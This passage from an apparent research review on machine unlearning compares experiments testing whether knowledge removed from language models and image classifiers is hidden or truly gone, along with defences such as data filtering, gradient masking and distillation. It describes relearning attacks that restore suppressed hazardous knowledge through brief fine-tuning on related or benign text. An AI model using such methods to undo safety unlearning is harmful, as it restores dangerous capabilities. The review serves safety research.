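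I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Suppose that both years are equally likely beforehand. The mutual information is 1 bit if the weights always reveal the year, and 0 if they allow nothing better than a guess. Nobody can calculate it for a real model, because that would require considering every possible way to use the weights, but any recovery attempt sets a lower limit. If an attacker answers 90% of such questions correctly, the weights must hold at least 0.53 bits per answer on average. If the attacker answers only half correctly, the lower limit is 0, and the true amount could be anything up to 1 bit.

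The simplest attempt is to train the unlearned model on the forgotten facts again, but this may just teach them anew. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by testing facts that the retraining leaves out:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V, and make the model unlearn both.
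3. Train the unlearned model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Training on T can't bring back the facts in V if unlearning removed them, but if unlearning only made the model avoid questions of this kind, training on T may lead it to answer questions about both sets again.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. T contained 628 facts and V 157. Retraining took at most six passes through T, or 3,768 examples. They tried six step sizes, kept the most successful one, and averaged the results over two choices of V. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing the facts in only one format.

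The pretrained facts came from three collections: years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger adjusted each method so that it cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

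For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so even a model that knows nothing has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 80% after retraining, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. A rate of 88% then means a score of 70.4%, which is about 83% of the original model's lead over guessing and so still most of the knowledge.

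Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the years so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still restored most of the forgotten years. It often did so even when they unlearned without the retain loss, so the need to protect other knowledge can't explain why the methods failed.

### Checking that the test doesn't teach the answers

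Training on T might still help indirectly with V. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented names and gave each a random year of birth. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, only slightly above guessing, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. Choosing the best of several settings also raises such a score slightly.

This control covers only the invented birthdays. The same control for pretrained facts would require another model pretrained without them. Retraining may also have given the unlearned model useful practice with multiple-choice questions, but that practice can't teach it the year of an unrelated event.

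Deeb and Roger also taught the birthdays to the model by fine-tuning, unlearned them, and ran the same test. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain loss and for training on wrong answers. The model that was never taught the birthdays scored 31.2%, which would correspond to a recovery rate of 33% if the original model scored 95%, so these two methods came close to complete removal.

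The same methods therefore seem to have removed fine-tuned facts while only suppressing pretrained ones. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Their result agrees with the difference Chew and colleagues found, and it has the same weakness as evidence for the age claim. The birthdays were new to the model, but they were also isolated facts that nothing else in the model depended on, and Deeb and Roger tested only one such collection. The result is another reason to doubt that good scores on TOFU carry over to pretrained knowledge.

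Fine-tuned facts can also stay hidden in the weights. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays to 98% accuracy by changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on these fell to 35%, while accuracy on the other birthdays was 82%. The frozen layers must still have held the information, and retraining on T quickly brought accuracy back to 83%. So the test can find hidden facts even when a model has suppressed only some people's birthdays.

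The test could still miss facts that a method had hidden in separate parts of the network, because restoring one fact would not necessarily restore the others. It also doesn't work for capabilities, because an ability such as writing code is hard to divide into pieces where learning one doesn't help with the others.

### Text that is only loosely related

Shengyuan Hu and colleagues studied how little retraining data can have in common with the forgotten material and still restore it. They made a model unlearn hazardous knowledge from WMDP, then trained it briefly on general public text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. A second language model rated the first model's answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10.

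| Unlearning method (with LoRA) | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The ratings probably overstate how much knowledge came back. Unlearned models can produce garbled text, and training on ordinary prose may have improved their writing as well as restored knowledge. Hu and colleagues did not retrain a model that had never learned the material, a comparison that would have shown how much of the improvement came from better writing.

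Their test with invented authors from TOFU is less open to this objection. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten authors, then retrained it on text about them that never mentioned certain book titles. After light unlearning, the missing titles returned in more than 70% of cases. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover, and the success rate fell again when retraining went past 40 steps.

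To study the cause, Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn them. They retrained the model on the same strings cut off after "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" during retraining. As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark". The table shows how often the whole pair returned.

| Retraining | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
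|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Repetition had a large effect here, as it did in the forgetting experiments by Davidson and Mozer and by Jagielski and colleagues. All the strings were equally old, so age did not contribute to this effect.

The type of retraining text also mattered, as a shared word was not enough by itself to restore the pair. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so only 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish. English women's names, which had the same form as the original strings but did not include the pair, restored it 20% of the time.

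### Similar wording and similar topics

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar wording restores more than a similar topic does. They measured the similarity of two texts as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer text)

For example, "born in Rome" and "born in Oslo" are each 12 characters long and differ by four edits, so their similarity is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67.

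Researchers made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearn ten authors from the TOFU dataset and tested whether it could still give their full names. They compared retraining it on other questions about the same ten authors with retraining it on questions asking for the full names of different authors. On average, the name questions about different authors were more similar to the test questions (0.45) than the other questions about the same authors were (0.23).

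After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on text about the same authors restored none of the names, even after many steps, but retraining on different authors' names restored forgotten names after only a few. This is surprising because text about the same authors can contain the names the model has to recall. For example, one question about them is where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Only an exact full name counted as a success, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

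The forgotten names seem to return because unlearning mostly suppressed the wrong words. The answers to the name questions begin with nearly the same phrase, such as "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the answer, but Yoon and colleagues found that it affected the repeated phrase more than the name. Training on other authors' names restores the phrase, and the forgotten name can then follow it. Palit and colleagues found something similar in ordinary fine-tuning, where a shift shared by many facts made them unreadable and reversing it made them readable again.

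An earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that retraining an unlearned model on a closely related topic restores the most knowledge. Yoon and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the size of BLUR's text collections, which meant that models got more retraining on some topics than on others. When they retrained for the same number of steps on every collection and recorded the best result along the way, most of the difference between topics disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about the books.

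The test by Deeb and Roger may also work so well partly because T and V have the same format, which makes their wording similar. That would not weaken their conclusion, since similar wording can only reactivate a year that the model still stores.

Yoon and colleagues also found that retraining with LoRA restored the names faster than retraining all the weights. The damage from unlearning may therefore be a fairly simple change that a small correction can reverse. Models trained to refuse the questions, rather than unlearned, were even more vulnerable.

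### Forgotten photographs

Researchers usually lack a retrained reference for a large language model. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, therefore used image classifiers that they could retrain from scratch. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual aeroplane photographs from a training set of 50,000 images. Typical photographs would not have tested forgetting, because a network recognises a typical aeroplane photograph even if it was not trained on it.

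The reference network classified slightly less than half of the unusual photographs correctly. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned networks for ten more passes on only the retained images. Their accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100%, while the reference network's accuracy did not change after the same training. Since this training included none of the forgotten photographs, the difference must come from traces in the unlearned networks' weights.

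Siddiqui and colleagues found somewhat weaker recovery when they replaced the retained images with new ones of the same kind. The retained images may be more effective because the network originally learned them together with the forgotten ones. Similarly, in Hinton and Plaut's early experiments, rehearsing part of an old set restored the rest.

A developer could therefore accidentally undo unlearning by continuing to train on data that the model is allowed to use. A common privacy check might not give any warning. The check classifies images as either forgotten training images or images that the network never saw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For SCRUB, one of the methods that failed the retraining test, the check was right 51.6% of the time.

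### Distance between weights

Retraining tests take effort and can miss things, so it would be useful to predict their results from the unlearned network. One simple measurement is the distance between the weights before and after unlearning. In the two-weight network described earlier, the distance from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48) is √(0.36² + 0.48²), or 0.6.

Of the methods that Siddiqui and colleagues compared, those that moved the weights least were generally the easiest to reverse. They also mixed the old and new weights in different proportions and measured the accuracy of each mixture. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original network and the retrained reference, which suggests that the two had settled in separate low points of the loss. It did not collapse between the original and the network unlearned with SCRUB. The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to retraining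 better than whether accuracy collapsed. One method designed to create a collapse succeeded, but it moved the weights only a little and resisted retraining less well than methods that moved them further.

However, the distance between weights can't measure knowledge directly. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, can change the weights a great deal without changing what the network computes. A large distance is a useful sign only for methods that don't make this kind of change.

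Siddiqui and colleagues cite work showing that rounding the weights of unlearned language models to fewer digits can alone restore knowledge, perhaps because unlearning changed the weights so little that rounding returned many of them to their old values. In Siddiqui and colleagues' own networks, rounding did not restore knowledge of the forgotten photographs.

### Reversible and irreversible change

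Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked at representations instead. They call a performance loss reversible if brief retraining restores performance to about its original level, and irreversible if performance stays low. The table shows the results of applying gradient ascent to a 6-billion-weight model for 100 removal requests in a row, then retraining it. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

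| Step size in unlearning | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

With a step size of 0.000005, the unlearned model looked almost as badly damaged as with 0.00003, but only the damage from the smaller steps was reversible. The internal measurements differed between these cases. Xu and colleagues measured how far the main direction of each layer's activity had turned, how far the activity had moved along it, and how sensitive the output was to each weight (its Fisher information). They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is close to 1 when the same inputs are similar to one another in both networks. When the damage was reversible, the representations stayed close to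 the original ones or returned to them during retraining, whereas in the irreversible cases many layers had changed and did not return.

These results are weaker evidence of hidden facts than they may seem. Xu and colleagues did some of the retraining on the forget set itself, which can teach the model those facts again and may explain why accuracy rose above its original level. But the representations recovered about as well when the retraining text came from the retain set or was unrelated to either set.

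The irreversible cases were not successful removals either. Xu and colleagues distinguish lasting damage to the whole model from the result a developer wants, a lasting loss confined to the forget set. In their main results, wherever accuracy on the forget set stayed low, accuracy on the retained material had also fallen. The measurements therefore predicted whether retraining could repair the model, not whether a particular fact was gone.

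### Comparison with retrained networks

*Erased, but Not Gone* uses CKA to compare unlearned image classifiers with ten networks retrained without one category of image. On the forgotten images, another retrained network had a similarity of 0.80 to these ten, while the original network had 0.58. Unlearning with SCRUB reduced accuracy on the forgotten category to zero, but it also lowered the similarity to 0.52, so by this measure it made the network slightly less like a retrained one.

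The mismatch was often worse on the retained images. The researchers compared the average direction in which unlearning and retraining changed the representations, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). SCRUB scored 0.93 on forgotten images but −0.28 on retained ones, while another retrained network scored 0.96 and 0.54.

According to the paper, networks with such mismatches recovered the forgotten category faster when the researchers trained them again on a few of its images. But low similarity doesn't always mean that knowledge remains. A method called UNSIR had the lowest score on forgotten images, 0.02, but it had also reduced accuracy on the retained images from 98% to 28%. Damage that severe makes a network unlike a retrained one whether or not it still holds the old knowledge. The researchers take a close match to mean that their measurements found no sign of a problem, not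 as proof that removal was complete.

### Dominant and minor components

A fourth measurement concerns where in a representation the changes occur. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded the internal activity of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights as it processed the forget set. A few directions, which they call dominant components, accounted for most of the variation in this activity, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

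Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of this change retraining reversed:

share reversed = (value after unlearning − value after retraining) / (value after unlearning − original value)

If the activity along a direction is 10 at first, 2 after unlearning and 9.2 after retraining, then retraining has recovered (9.2 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 90%, of the lost activity. This share was often above 90% for dominant components and much lower for minor ones.

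In their simplified theory, this share is about

1 − e^(−cσ²t)

where σ² is the variation along a direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose that cσ² is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. Ten steps then reverse 99% of the change in the dominant component but only 5% of the change in the minor one.

The theory assumes that the retraining text and the forgotten text have the same dominant components. This is plausible because these components reflect what many texts have in common. It also fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that unlearning mainly suppressed phrases that many answers shared and affected the names themselves less.

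Unlike the other measurements, this one led to a prediction that Xiao and colleagues could test on pretrained knowledge. If changes to dominant components are easy to reverse, unlearning that mainly changes minor components should last longer.

### Methods that resist retraining better

Xiao and colleagues built a method called minor component unlearning on this prediction. It removes the dominant components from a representation before calculating the unlearning loss. If a representation is (5, 1) and the dominant direction is (1, 0), the loss acts only on (0, 1). The researchers combined the method with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains parts of each layer to produce output unrelated to their previous output. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from each gradient step.

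They used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on 80% of the forgotten questions and testing on the rest. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
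| RMU, CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU, CIR, minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The best combination kept accuracy after retraining to 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so retraining recovered about a fifth of the original model's lead over guessing, compared with about 94% for MLP Breaking alone. Most of this improvement came from CIR. Concentrating on minor components helped little by itself, especially with RMU, but when combined with CIR it lowered accuracy after retraining by another 5.6 percentage points.

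This is the best evidence among these experiments that unlearning can make pretrained knowledge hard to recover without ruining the model, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge has been removed. In the simplified theory, changes to minor components also reverse after more steps, although Xiao and colleagues argue that even then an attacker could not reliably reconstruct them.

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to move the weights further from their original values. Their simplest method, weight distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains the network on the retained images. The table compares weight distortion with an existing method that trains on the retained images while steadily shrinking the weights. The last two columns give results after the retraining test.

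| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forgotten photographs, unlearned | Forgotten photographs, retrained | New images, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Shrinking weights | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight distortion resisted retraining after a single pass, but the network still recognised more of the forgotten photographs than the reference did, and it lost about four points of accuracy on new images. The original training took 300 passes and about three hours. Unlearning for 100 passes took about two and a half hours, so a method that needs all 100 saves very little time compared with retraining from scratch. One pass of unlearning takes about a hundredth of those two and a half hours.

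The benefit was smaller on higher-resolution photographs. After retraining, accuracy on the forgotten images was 93.4% for SCRUB, 78.9% for weight distortion, and 73.9% for a method that directly maximises the distance between old and new weights, compared with 63.5% for the reference. For a larger network, the paper describes the distance-maximising method as susceptible to retraining in one place and highly resistant in another.

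Adding noise and then training on old data resembles the way Ash and Adams reduced the lasting effect of early training. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) goes further by repeatedly blending the weights with random ones. Enough repetitions would make the weights resemble those of an untrained network, which would remove the unwanted knowledge along with everything else. The developer therefore has to restore any useful knowledge that the blending destroys. The paper's goal of delaying relearning is also open to Deeb and Roger's objection that a method can slow later training without removing knowledge.

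As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues used another language model to rewrite the questions about authors' names in many different ways before unlearning. The unlearning method itself did not change. Gradient ascent then suppressed the names about as strongly as the surrounding phrases. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on name questions about other authors no longer brought any names back. Unlearning also needed fewer steps, so it did less damage. The average score for authors the model was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewriting. But the retraining questions still had their original wording, and a test with equally varied questions would have been harder to pass.

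A model that resists one retraining test may not resist another. TAR, a method designed to protect language models against further training, added no resistance in the image experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a language model's representations of harmful text to make later fine-tuning harder. When they fine-tuned with a wider range of step sizes and training lengths than in their other tests, the protected model reached the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original.

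## Experiments that filter data, isolate knowledge or train a new copy

When an unlearned model quickly relearns the forgotten material, its speed should be compared with that of a model that never learned it. Most of the retraining tests on language models did not include this comparison. Researchers can make such a model by leaving the material out of pretraining, by confining it to weights that they later delete, or by training a new network to copy the outputs of an unlearned one.

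### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text after filtering. They wanted to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured using WMDP's biology questions. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from research papers on the unwanted topics, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then searched every training document for them and kept any document with fewer than two. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this point.
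2. A much smaller model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the remaining 8%. The researchers discarded documents that scored above a threshold.

On a test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The second stage is meant to recover some of the wrongly flagged documents. Building and running both stages took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model.

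The researchers also had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for guessing. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version, the model doesn't see the options, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing scores 25% in this version too.

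Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a midtraining stage with more scientific text. The table shows the unfiltered model and three of the filtered ones.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
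| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but scored 9 to 10 points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because the options still contained clues or because knowledge of general biology helped. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

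### How filtered models respond to further training

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the unwanted topics. In earlier studies, other safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models protected after pretraining.

Training on harmless text showed a clearer difference between the methods. Doshi and Stickland had found that unrelated text could restore unlearned knowledge. Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. The same articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, because those models had no such knowledge to restore.

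The 10,000 steps are a less impressive barrier. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models processed in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running a few thousand more steps would add little expense. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a change to the filtered models' weights that takes little compute and leaves their answers the same can eliminate or even reverse their advantage in recovery time. How fast a network learns therefore depends on both the form of its weights and what it already knows. This makes the number of steps to recovery a poor measure of how much knowledge was missing, but it doesn't show that the filtered models held that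 knowledge.

Filtering also leaves a model able to use information in the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this task, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text when both were used together.

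Filtering also seems to work less well for dispositions than for knowledge. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

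The main practical drawback is that a developer who discovers an unwanted subject after pretraining has to pretrain again. Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 processor-hours.

### Filtering individual words

Filtering individual tokens can remove an unwanted paragraph without discarding the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used this approach to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. One version left the medical tokens in the input but excluded the model's errors in predicting them from the training loss. The other excluded the same errors and replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

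The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

The figure of 7,000 probably overstates the loss of medical knowledge, because a model that was never trained to produce medical words will give them low probabilities whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford recognised that this measure could favour token filtering and also tested the largest models with exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in subjects further from medicine.

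Rathi and Radford then trained the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with placeholders, but only 1.5 times fewer than the one trained on filtered documents. The document filter probably left a good deal of medical content in the data. A filtered model is a poor stand-in for one that never learned the subject if the filter misses much of the relevant material.

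The models trained with placeholders could still recognise medical questions, although they knew no medicine. After brief training to refuse such questions, they refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. But they were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse only one of the two.

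### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing lets a network learn the unwanted subject, but confines it to a part of the network that developers can locate. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tested it on a language model with 28 million weights. When models were retrained on 64 examples of the unwanted subject, one originally trained on filtered data was still the most resistant to recovering it.

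Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject.
2. Mark texts that are clearly about this subject and some that clearly aren't. Leave the others unmarked.
3. For a text marked as unwanted, run the whole network and compute all the gradients, then set the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
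4. For a text marked as wanted, switch the reserved weights off, so that the ordinary weights learn to manage without them.
5. Train on unmarked texts in the normal way.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose a biology article gives a gradient of 0.4 for an ordinary weight and 0.2 for a reserved one, and the step size is 0.1. Normal training would lower the first weight by 0.04 and the second by 0.02. Masking leaves the first weight unchanged and still lowers the second by 0.02.

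The original version of gradient routing blocked the gradients earlier in the calculation. This disturbed the updates to other weights and still let some unwanted material reach ordinary weights.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without these articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

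| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after normal pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

These figures provide the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from tests of relearning time. If learning biology for the first time takes 85 million tokens and relearning it after RMU takes 13 million, the savings are (85 − 13) / 85, or about 85%. RMU evidently left much of the knowledge in place.

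The masked model may have resisted retraining slightly better than the first filtered model because it was slightly weaker in general. It performed as well on other subjects as a normal model trained with 5 or 6% less computation. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. The two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages of retraining, so masking seems to have resisted retraining about as well as filtering.

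### Unwanted text that nobody marked

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as from any other. Masking is designed to do better. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a network with 64 million weights but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unmarked. After they deleted the reserved weights, the network predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary one that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio leakage:

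leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage is 100% by definition with filtering. Leakage with masking stayed below about 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unmarked, and it fell as the networks grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

The proposed explanation is that the process reinforces itself. Training on marked Spanish text makes the reserved weights good at Spanish, so the model also uses them for unmarked Spanish text, and training on that text mostly changes them. Measurements of the gradients partly support this. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. But the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone can't explain why the ordinary weights learned so little Spanish.

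English and Spanish are also unusually easy to separate. The biology experiment is more realistic, but Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer questions like those in WMDP.

Two later papers extend the idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a large shared core and a separate removable module for each of several subjects, so that one pretraining run can produce models with different combinations of knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used larger models, with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier experiments. However, it froze the weights of pretrained models and added removable parts to them. It therefore tests whether developers can isolate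 what a model learns in fine-tuning, not whether they can remove knowledge from pretraining at that scale.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a network that behaves exactly as if it had never learned something has really lost it. They trained one language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", only on English. They then used distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" network gives to each possible next token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

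KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two agree.

Lee and colleagues used the oracle to teach two students, the model that knew Korean and a network with random initial weights. Both learned to match the oracle almost perfectly on English and Korean text. All three networks were then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle.

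This is some of the clearest evidence for the hiding claim. The first student's outputs resembled those of a retrained model, which is the goal of most unlearning methods, but its weights still gave it a large head start. The pattern was the same with arithmetic, where the oracle had practised addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

### Why suppressed knowledge does not pass to a new network

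Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues instead applied one of three unlearning methods to a model and distilled the result into a network with random weights. With each method, the new network relearned the forgotten material more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained on filtered data.

The new network, or student, has no knowledge of its own and learns only from the teacher's outputs. Suppose that, after unlearning, the teacher still holds the founding year of the World Health Organization in its weights but never gives 1948 a higher probability than 1949. The student can't learn the right year because none of the teacher's outputs indicate that 1948 is correct.

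The same reasoning implies that any knowledge still visible in the model's outputs can transfer to the new copy. In the arithmetic experiment, a method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly on the material to be forgotten, left 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU left 6.8% and 62%. Distillation after RMU also protected less against relearning than distillation after MaxEnt.

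### Partly randomising the old network

Training a new network from random weights takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damaged a copy of the unlearned network and used distillation to repair it. They changed each weight in the copy as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × random number

With α = 0 the network does not change, and with α = β = 1 it becomes a new random network. For example, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a random number of 0.3, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.22. Ash and Adams used almost the same operation to reduce the lasting effect of a network's early training.

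More damage to the network slowed its relearning of the removed knowledge, but also made it take longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method made the network as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation needed for that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

That estimate counts training steps. In distillation the teacher also processes every text, which by the usual rule of thumb adds about a third to the computation for each step. If the steps were otherwise alike, the method would take between 80% and 107% of the computation for retraining, so most or all of the saving could disappear, though the advantage in labelling would remain.

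The method worked less well on knowledge from real pretraining. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and tested it on WMDP. Relearning became slower, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

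### Timing, labels and computation

The three approaches suit developers in different situations.

| | Data filtering | Selective gradient masking | Unlearning and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to choose the subject | Before pretraining | Before pretraining | After pretraining |
| Labels | For all the data | For clear cases, with some tolerance for gaps | For about 0.01% of the data |
| Computation | Under 1% more than normal pretraining | 5–6% more than normal pretraining | 60–80% as many steps as retraining |
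| Resistance to retraining | Highest overall | Similar to filtering, in a model with 254 million weights | Close to filtering with 100 million weights, less clear with 2 billion |

With masking, the developer can decide after training whether to delete the reserved weights, and can keep the complete model for trusted users such as medical researchers. Filtering would require two pretraining runs to produce both a complete model and one without the knowledge.

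The Wikipedia experiment also allows a rough comparison between adding and removing the same subject, which most of the evidence on the cost claim does not. Bringing the filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level in biology took 85 million tokens of biology text and 85 million of other text. That total of 170 million is less than 5% of the 3.7 billion tokens used in pretraining. A developer who had the unfiltered model and wanted one that had never learned biology would have to repeat all of pretraining. By this measure, removing biology takes more than 20 times as much computation as adding it.

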